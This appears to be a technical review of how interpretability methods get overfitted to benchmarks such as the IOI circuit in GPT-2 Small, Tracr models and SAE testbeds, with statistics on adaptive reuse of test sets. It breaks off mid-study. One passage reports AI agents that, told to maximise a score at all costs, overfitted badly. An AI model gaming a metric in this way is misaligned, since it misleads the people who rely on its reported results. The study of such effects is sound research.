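# Overfitting interpretability methods to public benchmarks and testbeds

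## What does it mean to overfit an interpretability method to a benchmark?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out how a neural network computes its answers by analyzing the computation inside it, not just its inputs and outputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou et al., 2024) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. An interpretability method is a procedure that takes a network and returns a claim about which of its parts do what. These claims are hard to check because, for most networks, nobody knows the true answer. Researchers therefore try new methods on testbeds, which are models, tasks or datasets where they know the right answer or have at least settled on one. A benchmark is one or more testbeds with fixed data and a fixed score, which lets researchers rank methods.

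Developers overfit an interpretability method to a benchmark when they repeatedly adjust the method to improve its score on that benchmark, and the gains do not hold elsewhere.

### Circuits, ablation and features

Much of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a block called an MLP, which processes each position separately. A circuit is the subset of these components and their connections that carries out a given task. One small circuit has two heads. Suppose the input is "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", with "Dursley" split into "D", "urs" and "ley". At "urs", one head stores the information that the previous piece was "D". At the second "D", another head uses that information to raise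 the probability that "urs" comes next.

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs) and seeing what changes. For example, to study the prompt "The capital city of France is", a researcher can run the model on the same sentence about Italy, record what one head outputs, and paste that into the run about France. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the head was carrying information about the country. The researcher could instead paste in zeros or the head's average output over many prompts. The average keeps whatever is constant across those prompts, such as the fact that a city name comes next, while zeros remove that too.

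Doing this by hand for thousands of connections takes too long, so researchers developed automated circuit discovery. ACDC, a procedure by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, ablates connections one after another and discards any whose effect on the output falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, it keeps a connection that shifts the output by 0.3 and discards one that shifts it by 0.02.

Other methods look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Superposition makes this harder, because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles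 and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 reads as about 0.31 along its neighbour's direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a stored feature is useful to the extent that its value can be read back despite this interference.

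Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo superposition. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, chosen from a large set. For the pentagon network, an ideal SAE would have five latents and would turn each pair of numbers back into a description such as "feature 3 is on, the others are off". Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the latents' sizes, where λ is a number set by the developer. A large λ forces most latents to zero and makes the reconstruction worse.

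### Three public testbeds

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". One simple solution is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some of these mark the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name. This circuit is the accepted answer, but it is not certain, because nobody built it into the model and the paper reports gaps in its own account.

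*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that converts a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so that the model's mechanism is known with certainty. One of the programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x"; for the input "xacx" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, one MLP marks which tokens are "x", one attention head averages the marks, and the remaining layers do nothing. Anyone who runs a discovery method on this model can compare the result with that ground truth. However, Lindner and colleagues concede that such models are not necessarily realistic, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes continuing doubts that results on synthetic benchmarks carry over to naturally trained transformers.

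For SAEs, the matching testbeds are synthetic data and toy models like the pentagon network. A researcher picks the features, mixes them into activations, and checks whether the SAE's latents match them, so the ground truth is again exact. But Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### What a developer can adjust

The usual score for a circuit is faithfulness, how closely the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the full model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define it as a ratio:

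f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. The measure m is typically the logit difference, which is the margin between the raw scores the model gives the right and wrong answers. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it has the same margin as the full model.

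In the IOI task, for example, Wang and colleagues measured an average margin of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small, and their circuit fell short of it by 0.46, which leaves 3.10. If the fully ablated network favors neither name, then m(∅) = 0 and f = 3.10/3.56 = 0.87. Now suppose the replacement activations come from sentences where "John" is correct, so that the fully ablated network favors "John" by 3.56 and m(∅) = −3.56. If the circuit's own margin stays at 3.10, then f = (3.10 + 3.56)/(3.56 + 3.56) = 0.94, a higher score even though the circuit has not improved.

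The zero point is one setting among many. A developer who watches the score can change at least these:

- The threshold. A lower one keeps more connections, which usually raises faithfulness and makes the circuit larger. Mueller and colleagues take this choice away by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and reporting the area between the resulting curve and 1, so that 0 is best.
- The ablation type. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, they tested edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to ablating each connection in turn. It scored 0.29 on that distance when it used average activations and 0.03 when it used activations from altered prompts. They had expected a gap, partly because the benchmark's own scoring also uses altered prompts.
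- The loss terms, such as λ in an SAE.
- The prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the IOI circuit scores systematically higher when the repeated name comes first in the sentence.
- The layer. Mueller and colleagues tried a method that learns the directions in which a network stores a chosen variable. For one variable in a set of school science questions, it reached 74 per cent accuracy in Llama 3.1 averaged over layers and 84 per cent at the best layer.
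- The metric: logit difference, probability, or a distance between whole output distributions. Even the order of averaging counts. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher IOI scores when they computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, instead of averaging first.
- The baseline. A tuned newcomer looks better beside an older method left at its default settings.

Even two options at each of these seven points give 128 possible procedures, many of them defensible. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. The IOI circuit scores 87 per cent under the original procedure, but above 100 per cent or below 0 under other reasonable ones. These results show how much a developer's choices can change a score, but not whether anyone chose a procedure for that reason.

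In ordinary machine learning, an algorithm overfits by adjusting a model's parameters to chance features of its training data. With an interpretability method, the developer does the fitting when she runs the method on a benchmark, checks the score, changes a setting, and keeps the change if the score went up. Activation patching trains no parameters, but after fifty rounds of this, its threshold, prompts and ablation type carry information about the testbed, just as trained weights would. She can do this without intending to, because each change can look like a sensible fix.

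Mueller and colleagues warn in a footnote that studying the same tasks "can lead to hill-climbing on narrow distributions". Hill-climbing means keeping any small change that raises the score. Of their four tasks, they chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and two multiple-choice question answering tasks because researchers had not. The footnote includes no estimate of how often such hill-climbing happens.

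### Three ways for a gain to fail

Suppose that tuning raises a method's score by 10 points on a set of IOI prompts, by 7 on new prompts from the same templates, and by 2 on a different task in a different model. Then 3 points of the gain fail to carry over to new prompts, and another 5 fail to carry over to the new task and model. There may also be a third failure that wouldn't show up in any of these scores.

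The 3 points that vanish on new prompts are a selection effect. Every score depends partly on luck, from the sample of prompts or the random seed, and a developer who keeps the best of many trials tends to keep a lucky one. To check for this, the developer can score the method on a fresh sample from the same testbed after tuning has stopped. The size of the effect depends on the number of trials and on the noise in the score, which varies enormously between measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports five runs of each evaluation on the same SAE, with only the random seed changed. On some measures the standard deviation was at most 0.3 per cent of the mean. On another, whose values lie close to zero, it was 16 to 39 per cent, so a developer could get a better score without changing the SAE, by running the evaluation again. Circuit discovery is prone to the same problem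 because, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out, its methods often scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses along the way.

A fresh sample from IOI would confirm the next 5 points, because they are real on that task. They are absent on the other task, so they reflect tuning to the testbed, which only a new testbed can expose. The MIB results show a similar pattern. Exact edge activation patching, which ablates each connection individually rather than approximating the effect, had the best distance score of any method on IOI in GPT-2 Small, at 0.02 (lower is better). On the same task in Qwen-2.5, a model that interpretability researchers have studied much less, it scored 0.49, while the best method scored 0.01 and random circuits 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, so the result doesn't prove that anyone had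 tuned the method to GPT-2. It does show that the best method on one model can do poorly on another. The choice of testbeds makes the problem worse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the phrase "streetlight interpretability" for the habit of picking tasks because they are simple to define and study, which gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be.

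The remaining 2 points survive both tests, but they may still be worthless. In metric exploitation, the score rises even though the method recovers the mechanism no better. New prompts and new testbeds can both miss this because they are scored with the same flawed metric. A developer can detect it with a control, a case where the right score is known beforehand (a random circuit should do badly), or with a check against ground truth. Wang and colleagues ran into a mild version when they compared their IOI circuit with a naive one that left out several groups of heads. The naive circuit's margin came within 0.1 of the full model's, against 0.46 for the careful circuit, so a developer who followed faithfulness alone would have picked the naive one. Further ablations more readily showed that it lacked parts the model uses, but when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging ablations,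 both circuits did about equally badly.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They took pairs of equally large circuits that four discovery methods had found in pretrained language models, and compared each circuit's faithfulness score with how often it gave the full model's answer on held-out prompts. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that matched the model's answers less often had the higher faithfulness score. In small models with known mechanisms, some circuits that the researchers had altered also scored higher than the true circuit while reproducing less of the model's behaviour. They argue that ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the circuit's inputs, so a circuit can score well by suiting those artificial inputs. When they restored some of the original signals in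 100 selected cases where the worse circuit had scored higher, the better circuit scored higher in 96. Agreement with the model's answers was also measured under ablation, and it tests behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about the mechanism. The study shows that a developer could gain by exploiting the faithfulness metric, but not that any developer has done so.

The correct circuit can also depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues revisited a Tracr model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, in which Conmy and colleagues had counted one connection as part of the true circuit. The model uses that connection only for the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with zeros therefore breaks the model, but replacing it with the activation from another input has no effect. Three discovery methods that used the second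 kind of ablation had appeared to recover the circuit imperfectly. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit to fit that ablation and ran all three methods on connections instead of whole components, each method recovered the circuit perfectly, both in this model and in a second compiled model.

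## How does repeated testing on one benchmark inflate a score?

Suppose a developer has 20 variants of a circuit discovery method, each with a true score of 0.80, meaning its average over an unlimited supply of fresh prompts. She tests each variant on a finite sample, so each measured score is 0.80 plus a random error, and she reports the highest. This selection makes the reported score too high on average, by an amount that depends on the number of variants and the size of the errors.

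### The best of many equal variants

Let μ be the true score and σ the standard deviation of the random error, and suppose the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. A single variant has a 5 per cent chance of scoring more than 1.645σ above μ. With 20 variants, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. The same reasoning at every other height gives the full distribution of the best of k scores. Its average is μ + m(k)σ, where

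m(k) = ∫ z · k φ(z) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. With σ = 0.01, the results are:

| Variants tried | m(k) | Expected excess | Expected best score when the truth is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.019 | 0.819 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.025 | 0.825 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.032 | 0.832 |

An accuracy of 80 per cent measured on 1,600 prompts has a σ of 0.01, since √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,600) = 0.01. Four times as many prompts would halve σ and therefore the inflation. Extra trials add less and less inflation, because m(k) never exceeds √(2 ln k). Going from 20 trials to 1,000 adds less than 1.4σ.

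In practice the inflation is often smaller than this. Developers usually run all their variants on the same prompts, so an easy sample raises every variant's score without favoring any of them. If the variants' errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the best of 100 variants scores only 0.8σ above its true value. The excess also shrinks when one variant is better than the others by much more than σ, because it would score highest on almost any sample.

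Suppose the developer runs an older method only once, and it is as good as each of her 100 variants. If the errors are independent, her best variant will still score 0.025 higher on average.

### When each trial depends on the last

Developers usually look at a score and then decide what to try next, rather than writing down 100 variants in advance. Statisticians call this adaptive analysis. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why adaptive analysis breaks the usual statistical guarantees.

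If k variants are fixed in advance and scored between 0 and 1 on n test examples, the probability that any measured score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). The bound comes from adding up the k separate chances of a large error. Setting it to 5 per cent gives ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n). With 4,000 test examples, ε is 0.021 for one variant and 0.036 for 1,000 variants. Because ε grows as √(log k / n), testing 1,000 variants instead of one less than doubles it.

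This argument requires that nobody chose a variant by looking at the test examples, even indirectly through earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate how much can go wrong otherwise. Their attack targets a competition in which entrants must guess hidden labels, each 0 or 1, and a leaderboard returns the score of every submission:

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half the labels right.
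3. For each test item, take the label that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

With 4,000 hidden labels, a random list typically scores within about 0.8 percentage points of 50 per cent, and the kept lists average about 50.6 per cent. The majority vote combines these small advantages. With k = 1,000 random lists, the final submission would score about 61 per cent by a normal approximation, while the best single list would score about 52.6 per cent. On new labels the attacker would still score 50 per cent, because the attack learns nothing about the task. When Blum and Hardt ran it on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels, the final submission scored close to chance on 8,000 other labels.

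The error in this attack grows as √(k / n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the size of the test set. To keep the error constant, the organisers would have to enlarge the test set in proportion to the number of submissions, not just its logarithm.

Adopting every change that seems to improve an interpretability method can inflate its score much as voting over random guesses would, though nobody develops methods by voting. Suppose a developer tests fifty useless changes one at a time and adopts every one that seems to help. About half will seem to help by luck, and if the effects of the changes add up, the final score will include about 25 lucky errors. This inflates the score much more than keeping only the single luckiest change.

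### Two ways to ration feedback

Both papers propose a remedy, and both remedies work by limiting what the developer learns from each test. Dwork and colleagues let her do anything she likes with a training set, but she can reach a second set, the holdout, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

1. She submits a variant, and the algorithm computes its average score on each set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus a little random noise, the algorithm returns the training score. She learns only that the two sets agree.
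3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout score with noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

For example, if a variant scores 0.850 in training and 0.848 on the holdout, the developer sees 0.850. If it scores 0.91 in training and 0.86 on the holdout, she sees the holdout score plus noise, perhaps 0.862, and the budget falls by one. The noise limits how much any single holdout example can affect the answers, a property called differential privacy, so she can't tailor her method to particular examples.

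The holdout size that Dwork and colleagues require grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, and at most in proportion to the budget, but the constants in their proof are large. For 100 queries, a budget of ten and answers within 0.1 of the truth at 95 per cent confidence, the proof requires about 14 million holdout examples. That many are enough in the worst case, and far fewer may do in practice, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for choosing the size of a test set.

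The Ladder is a leaderboard that reports only improvements larger than a step size chosen by the organisers. Suppose the step is 0.01 and the best error rate so far is 0.20. The leaderboard still shows 0.20 after a submission at 0.195, but a submission at 0.183 changes it to 0.18, rounded to the nearest step. Since error rates lie between 0 and 1, there can be only about 100 such improvements, however many submissions arrive. The leaderboard's history therefore has a short description, which lets Blum and Hardt apply the argument for fixed lists to all possible histories at once. With k submissions and n test examples, the resulting error grows at most as (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). They also give a version that sets the step size automatically, using the standard error of the difference between two submissions.

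Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a stricter variant that returns only "improved" or "not improved". With 5,000 test examples and up to 50 submissions, they bound the error at 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder has a vulnerability that leads to severe overfitting when the test sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, which is a problem for any benchmark that many research groups share.

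### How much inflation do real benchmarks show?

These are worst cases, and the benchmarks that researchers have checked look much better. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that had been in heavy use for almost a decade. They drew 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested published models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

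The later models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets, even though they came after the most tuning to the old ones. If that tuning had caused these drops, the later models should have been the worst affected. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy was about 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7, so a model that had improved from 90 to 95 per cent on the old images gained about 8.5 points on the new ones. On ImageNet, the multiplier was 1.11. The rankings also barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first. On ImageNet, the leader fell to third and the fourth model rose to first, but both scored 72.2 per cent.

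Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They built three ImageNet test sets that differed in how readily human labellers had agreed with each label. Average accuracy varied by 14 points across the sets, although all the labels were correct. The researchers concede that their test would miss overfitting that affected every model equally.

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, normally splits each test set at random into two parts. It uses the public part to score submissions during the competition and the private part to decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. In most of them, the scores agreed closely. Even among the top tenth of submissions, any gap was typically below one percentage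 point.

Of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, five had much larger gaps between public and private scores. One had a faulty split, three had 209 or fewer examples in the public or private part of the test set, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The authors suggest using at least 10,000 test examples. These five cases show that a large gap can have causes other than overfitting, although *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of Kaggle's first 15 years, treats large gaps as a sign of overfitting.

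Roelofs and colleagues did not analyze rankings, because chance alone can reorder entries with nearly equal scores. In one particle physics competition, however, a team that adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score dropped from first place to eighth on the private data, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the top public entry on the search benchmark of the same name came third or fourth on average on 45 private queries, though chance can have a large effect with so few queries.

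Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran the most direct recent test of this effect in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they trained one model with each of 30 random hyperparameter settings, then compared the setting that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised average test accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, depending on the type of model, and by 0.99 to 1.58 points on MRPC, a much smaller benchmark for recognising paraphrases. Both procedures picked the same setting in nearly half the CIFAR-10 runs. The ranking of eight model types stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one pair of adjacent model types swapped places on each of the other two.

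The rankings held because every model was tuned the same way. On MRPC, DeBERTa led RoBERTa by 86.23 to 85.96 per cent when both were tuned on validation data. RoBERTa reached 87.13 per cent when tuned on the test set, so it would have ranked first if its developers alone had done that. Fregonara and colleagues note that random search is a weak way to exploit a test set, and that they studied one search at a time, not a community working on the same data for years.

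Blum and Hardt suggest that scores inflate so little because researchers who respond only to clear improvements are following the Ladder without knowing it. Bertran and colleagues add that successful strategies can usually be described briefly, which leaves little room for quirks of the test data. They had AI agents develop models on eight datasets, then gave new agents a summary of at most 32 tokens (word pieces), and the new agents largely matched the original results. But when the first agents could see the validation data and were told to maximise their score at all costs, they overfitted badly, and other agents working from a short summary did not reproduce their advantage.

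In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) find that the Ladder's protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria. A submission that sets no overall record may still be the best on some combination of tasks, so many more submissions count as improvements and reveal information about the test set. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions, but once the number of criteria is around log k, it must grow with √k. They attacked four language model benchmarks using between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. When the feedback revealed only new overall records, the attacker took a false first place in 48.5 per cent of trials on average. This rose to 95.2 per cent when the feedback revealed every set of task scores that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. They leave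 open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. The problem could matter for interpretability, where benchmarks often report several measures.

### A thousand prompts are one task

The evidence from images and Kaggle mostly concerns new examples of the same task, but an interpretability researcher usually wants to know whether a method will work on a new task and a new model. Even a thousand IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small test a method on only one task and one model.

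Suppose 20 variants of a method have the same average score across all the tasks and models that matter, but each variant's true score varies across those tasks and models with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sample of prompts adds noise of 0.01, for a total standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.01²) = 0.051. The variant that does best on IOI will then score about 1.87 × 0.051 = 0.095 above its overall average. On fresh IOI prompts, it will keep about 0.092 of this advantage, so the result will seem to hold up, but its expected advantage on an unrelated task in another model is zero.

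The values 0.05 and 0.01 are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever methods vary more between tasks than between samples of prompts. Adding prompts reduces only the variation between samples (the 0.01). This narrows the error bar on the score for IOI in GPT-2 Small, but that error bar doesn't measure the variation between tasks (the 0.05).

Prompts from the same template resemble each other, so the thousand prompts may provide less information than a thousand independent ones would. If scores within a template have a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand prompts spread evenly over Wang and colleagues' 15 templates provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. The Kaggle competition with the brain recordings had a similar flaw. Roelofs and colleagues treat its 4,000 recordings as effectively a very small test set.

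Benchmarks can have few tasks. The circuit benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has four. ARC Prize, a competition built on abstract puzzles, has 100 private tasks, and by 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that the organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. With n = 100 and k = 10,000, the formula for variants fixed in advance allows an error of 0.25, even without adaptive tuning.

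The finding that rankings hold up on a new test set may not carry over to interpretability benchmarks either. Recht and colleagues changed the images but kept the task, and they saw no fall comparable to that of exact activation patching when Mueller and colleagues moved IOI to another model. That fall is a single case, though, and may have an explanation other than overfitting.

A developer can generate new IOI prompts in seconds, so she can easily remove the part of the inflation that comes from reusing the same prompts. New tasks with a known circuit are much harder to get, since tracing the IOI circuit took Wang and colleagues a whole paper.

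## What goes wrong when the IOI circuit is the standard test?

Researchers have traced few circuits by hand, so they reuse the ones they have. They treat the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 Small as an answer key, and score an automatic method by how closely its output matches. A method then scores higher by reproducing the key, including any errors in it.

### What the 26 heads do

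Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output. For each head, they replaced what it sent to a chosen later component with what it would have sent on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the margin between the right and wrong names fell sharply, the head was part of the mechanism. They sorted the heads into seven classes, which do the following in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

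| Class | Heads | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Records that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | Looks back at the first "John" and notes its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Finds "went" through the previous-token heads' record, and also signals that "John" is a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | Reads the signal at the second "John" and steers the name movers away from "John" |
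| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | Pushes against the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | Takes over if the name movers stop working |

Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads began copying the name instead. Nobody knows for certain why two heads reduce the margin. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which lowers its training loss when it is wrong.

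The circuit reproduces 87 per cent of the model's margin, but Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the two margins. If the circuit were complete, the margins would stay close whichever heads they removed. The margins stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the sets that drove the margins furthest apart, they found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with a full-model margin of 3.56. The circuit therefore leaves out components that can matter a great deal.

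The IOI circuit also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP in place when they studied the circuit. In a separate experiment, they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, and the model could no longer do the task.

### How the circuit became an answer key

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC and scored it on how well it identified the connections in previously published circuits. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 connections, and the paper counts 1,041 of them as part of the IOI circuit. Suppose that at one threshold a method returns 1,200 connections, of which 800 are in the circuit. Its true-positive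 rate is 800/1,041, or 77 per cent, and its false-positive rate is 400/30,959, or 1.3 per cent. A third of the returned connections are wrong by the paper's count, but the false-positive rate is low because nearly all of the model's connections lie outside the circuit.

Besides IOI and two Tracr programs, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two other circuits that people had found by hand. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 Small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the docstring task, a four-layer model must supply the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. ACDC did well on greater-than, where all 68 connections it kept were in the human circuit.

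The same three tasks then became the usual test. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used them to compare ACDC with edge attribution patching, their faster approximation, which had the highest AUC on two of the three. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, used them to test CD-T, a method that splits each activation into a part due to a chosen head and a remainder, then tracks both through the network. CD-T averaged an AUC of 97 per cent, meaning that it ranks a random head from the reference circuit above a random head outside it about 97 per cent of the time. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) calls such circuits "canonical ground-truths".

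Most of these researchers knew the answer keys had faults. Conmy and colleagues expected the human circuits to include unnecessary connections and miss more important ones. Syed and colleagues wrote that imperfect circuits add noise to the score, and Hsu and colleagues called them an "imperfect reference standard". Arthur Conmy co-wrote the IOI, ACDC and attribution patching papers, so at least one person who scored methods against the IOI circuit knew its gaps well.

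### When a better circuit gets a worse mark

The docstring results show how scoring against a key can penalise a good answer. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak first identified eight heads in that circuit, then observed that three more helped. Hsu and colleagues used the first eight as the key. The circuit they published has nine distinct heads, five of which are in the key. The other four count as errors, but three of them are the heads that Heimersheim and Janiak added later.

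CD-T's circuit also does the task better than the key. On the prompts that Hsu and colleagues used, the full model's margin is 3.66, compared with 2.88 for the eight-head key, 3.24 for CD-T's circuit, and 3.52 for the eleven-head version. A developer who tuned CD-T to agree with the key would have to drop heads that help with the task.

Answer keys can also change as researchers reuse them. For the greater-than task, Hsu and colleagues kept only the published circuit's attention heads and left every MLP in the model, which they acknowledge makes it a different circuit. Their printed IOI key includes head 0 of layer 11, where Wang and colleagues have head 10, one of the two negative name movers. This may only be a misprint, but if the same error was in their code, CD-T lost credit for finding the right head.

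A more general problem comes from the choice of ablation. Miller and colleagues describe an ablation procedure by six choices, and in their comparison the IOI study and ACDC differ on four of them:

- Wang and colleagues ablated attention heads, while ACDC also covers MLPs.
- They tested whole heads or paths, while ACDC tests single connections.
- They substituted average activations, while ACDC substitutes activations from another prompt.
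- Their circuit specifies at which words each head matters, while ACDC treats all words alike.

These choices determine what counts as the right answer, as they did for the Tracr model that computes fractions. An IOI circuit found by substituting zeros must include the components that lead the model to predict a name at all, while one found by substituting averages only needs those that choose between the names. Miller and colleagues conclude that overlap with a "ground truth" circuit can mislead if the people who found that circuit used a different ablation. A method might then score poorly even though it found the correct circuit for its own ablation.

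On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that attribution patching's estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the effects they measured by actually patching each connection. Yet overall, attribution patching agreed with the keys better than ACDC, which does patch connections. This may be harmless, since the AUC depends only on how a method ranks the connections, but it means that a high score against these keys is weak evidence that a method measures effects accurately.

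### How well did the published circuits hold up?

In 2024, Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit by changing one part of the evaluation at a time. Its faithfulness fell when they substituted activations from another prompt instead of averages, and when they ablated at every word regardless of which words the circuit specifies. It rose substantially when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. When they ablated connections and respected the specified words, the closest match to the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, the median score was well over 100 per cent. Averaging activations over more sentences also raised the score.

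The average also hid large differences between prompts. A circuit that recovers 200 per cent of the margin on one prompt and none on the next averages a perfect 100 per cent but explains the model's behaviour on neither. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the IOI scores could span 50 percentage points, and that a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. They found similar problems in the docstring circuit and in a third circuit, for recalling which sport an athlete plays. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

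Wang and colleagues looked for inputs that would break the mechanism. If the model works by spotting the repeated name, they reasoned, it should struggle when both names repeat, so they added a sentence about Mary just before the one in which John gives something away. On such prompts, GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length was not the cause. This correct prediction, which they drew from the circuit, is good evidence that they understood something real. But their account describes what happens on 15 templates, and it does not cover the attention that the S-inhibition heads also paid to the second "Mary" in these slightly longer prompts.

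Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed formal tests of circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Hsu and colleagues applied one of them, which checks whether a circuit is more faithful than a given share of random circuits. Their IOI circuit contained 0.4 per cent of the model's nodes (here, heads at particular words), and it beat at least 80 per cent of random circuits as large as about 60 per cent of the model. The docstring circuit, which was much larger at 31.3 per cent, passed the same test against random circuits of up to about 80 per cent of the model. These results rule out luck as an explanation for the circuits' faithfulness. But the test is easy to pass, because the IOI mechanism is a chain and a random selection of heads will probably miss a link.

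### Is it a circuit for IOI in particular?

Neither agreement nor faithfulness shows whether a method has found the mechanism for one task or components that the model needs for nearly everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks, including IOI, in five newer and larger models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10 per cent of components (heads and whole MLPs) that a discovery method scored highest. The task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half the prompts. They then set that circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

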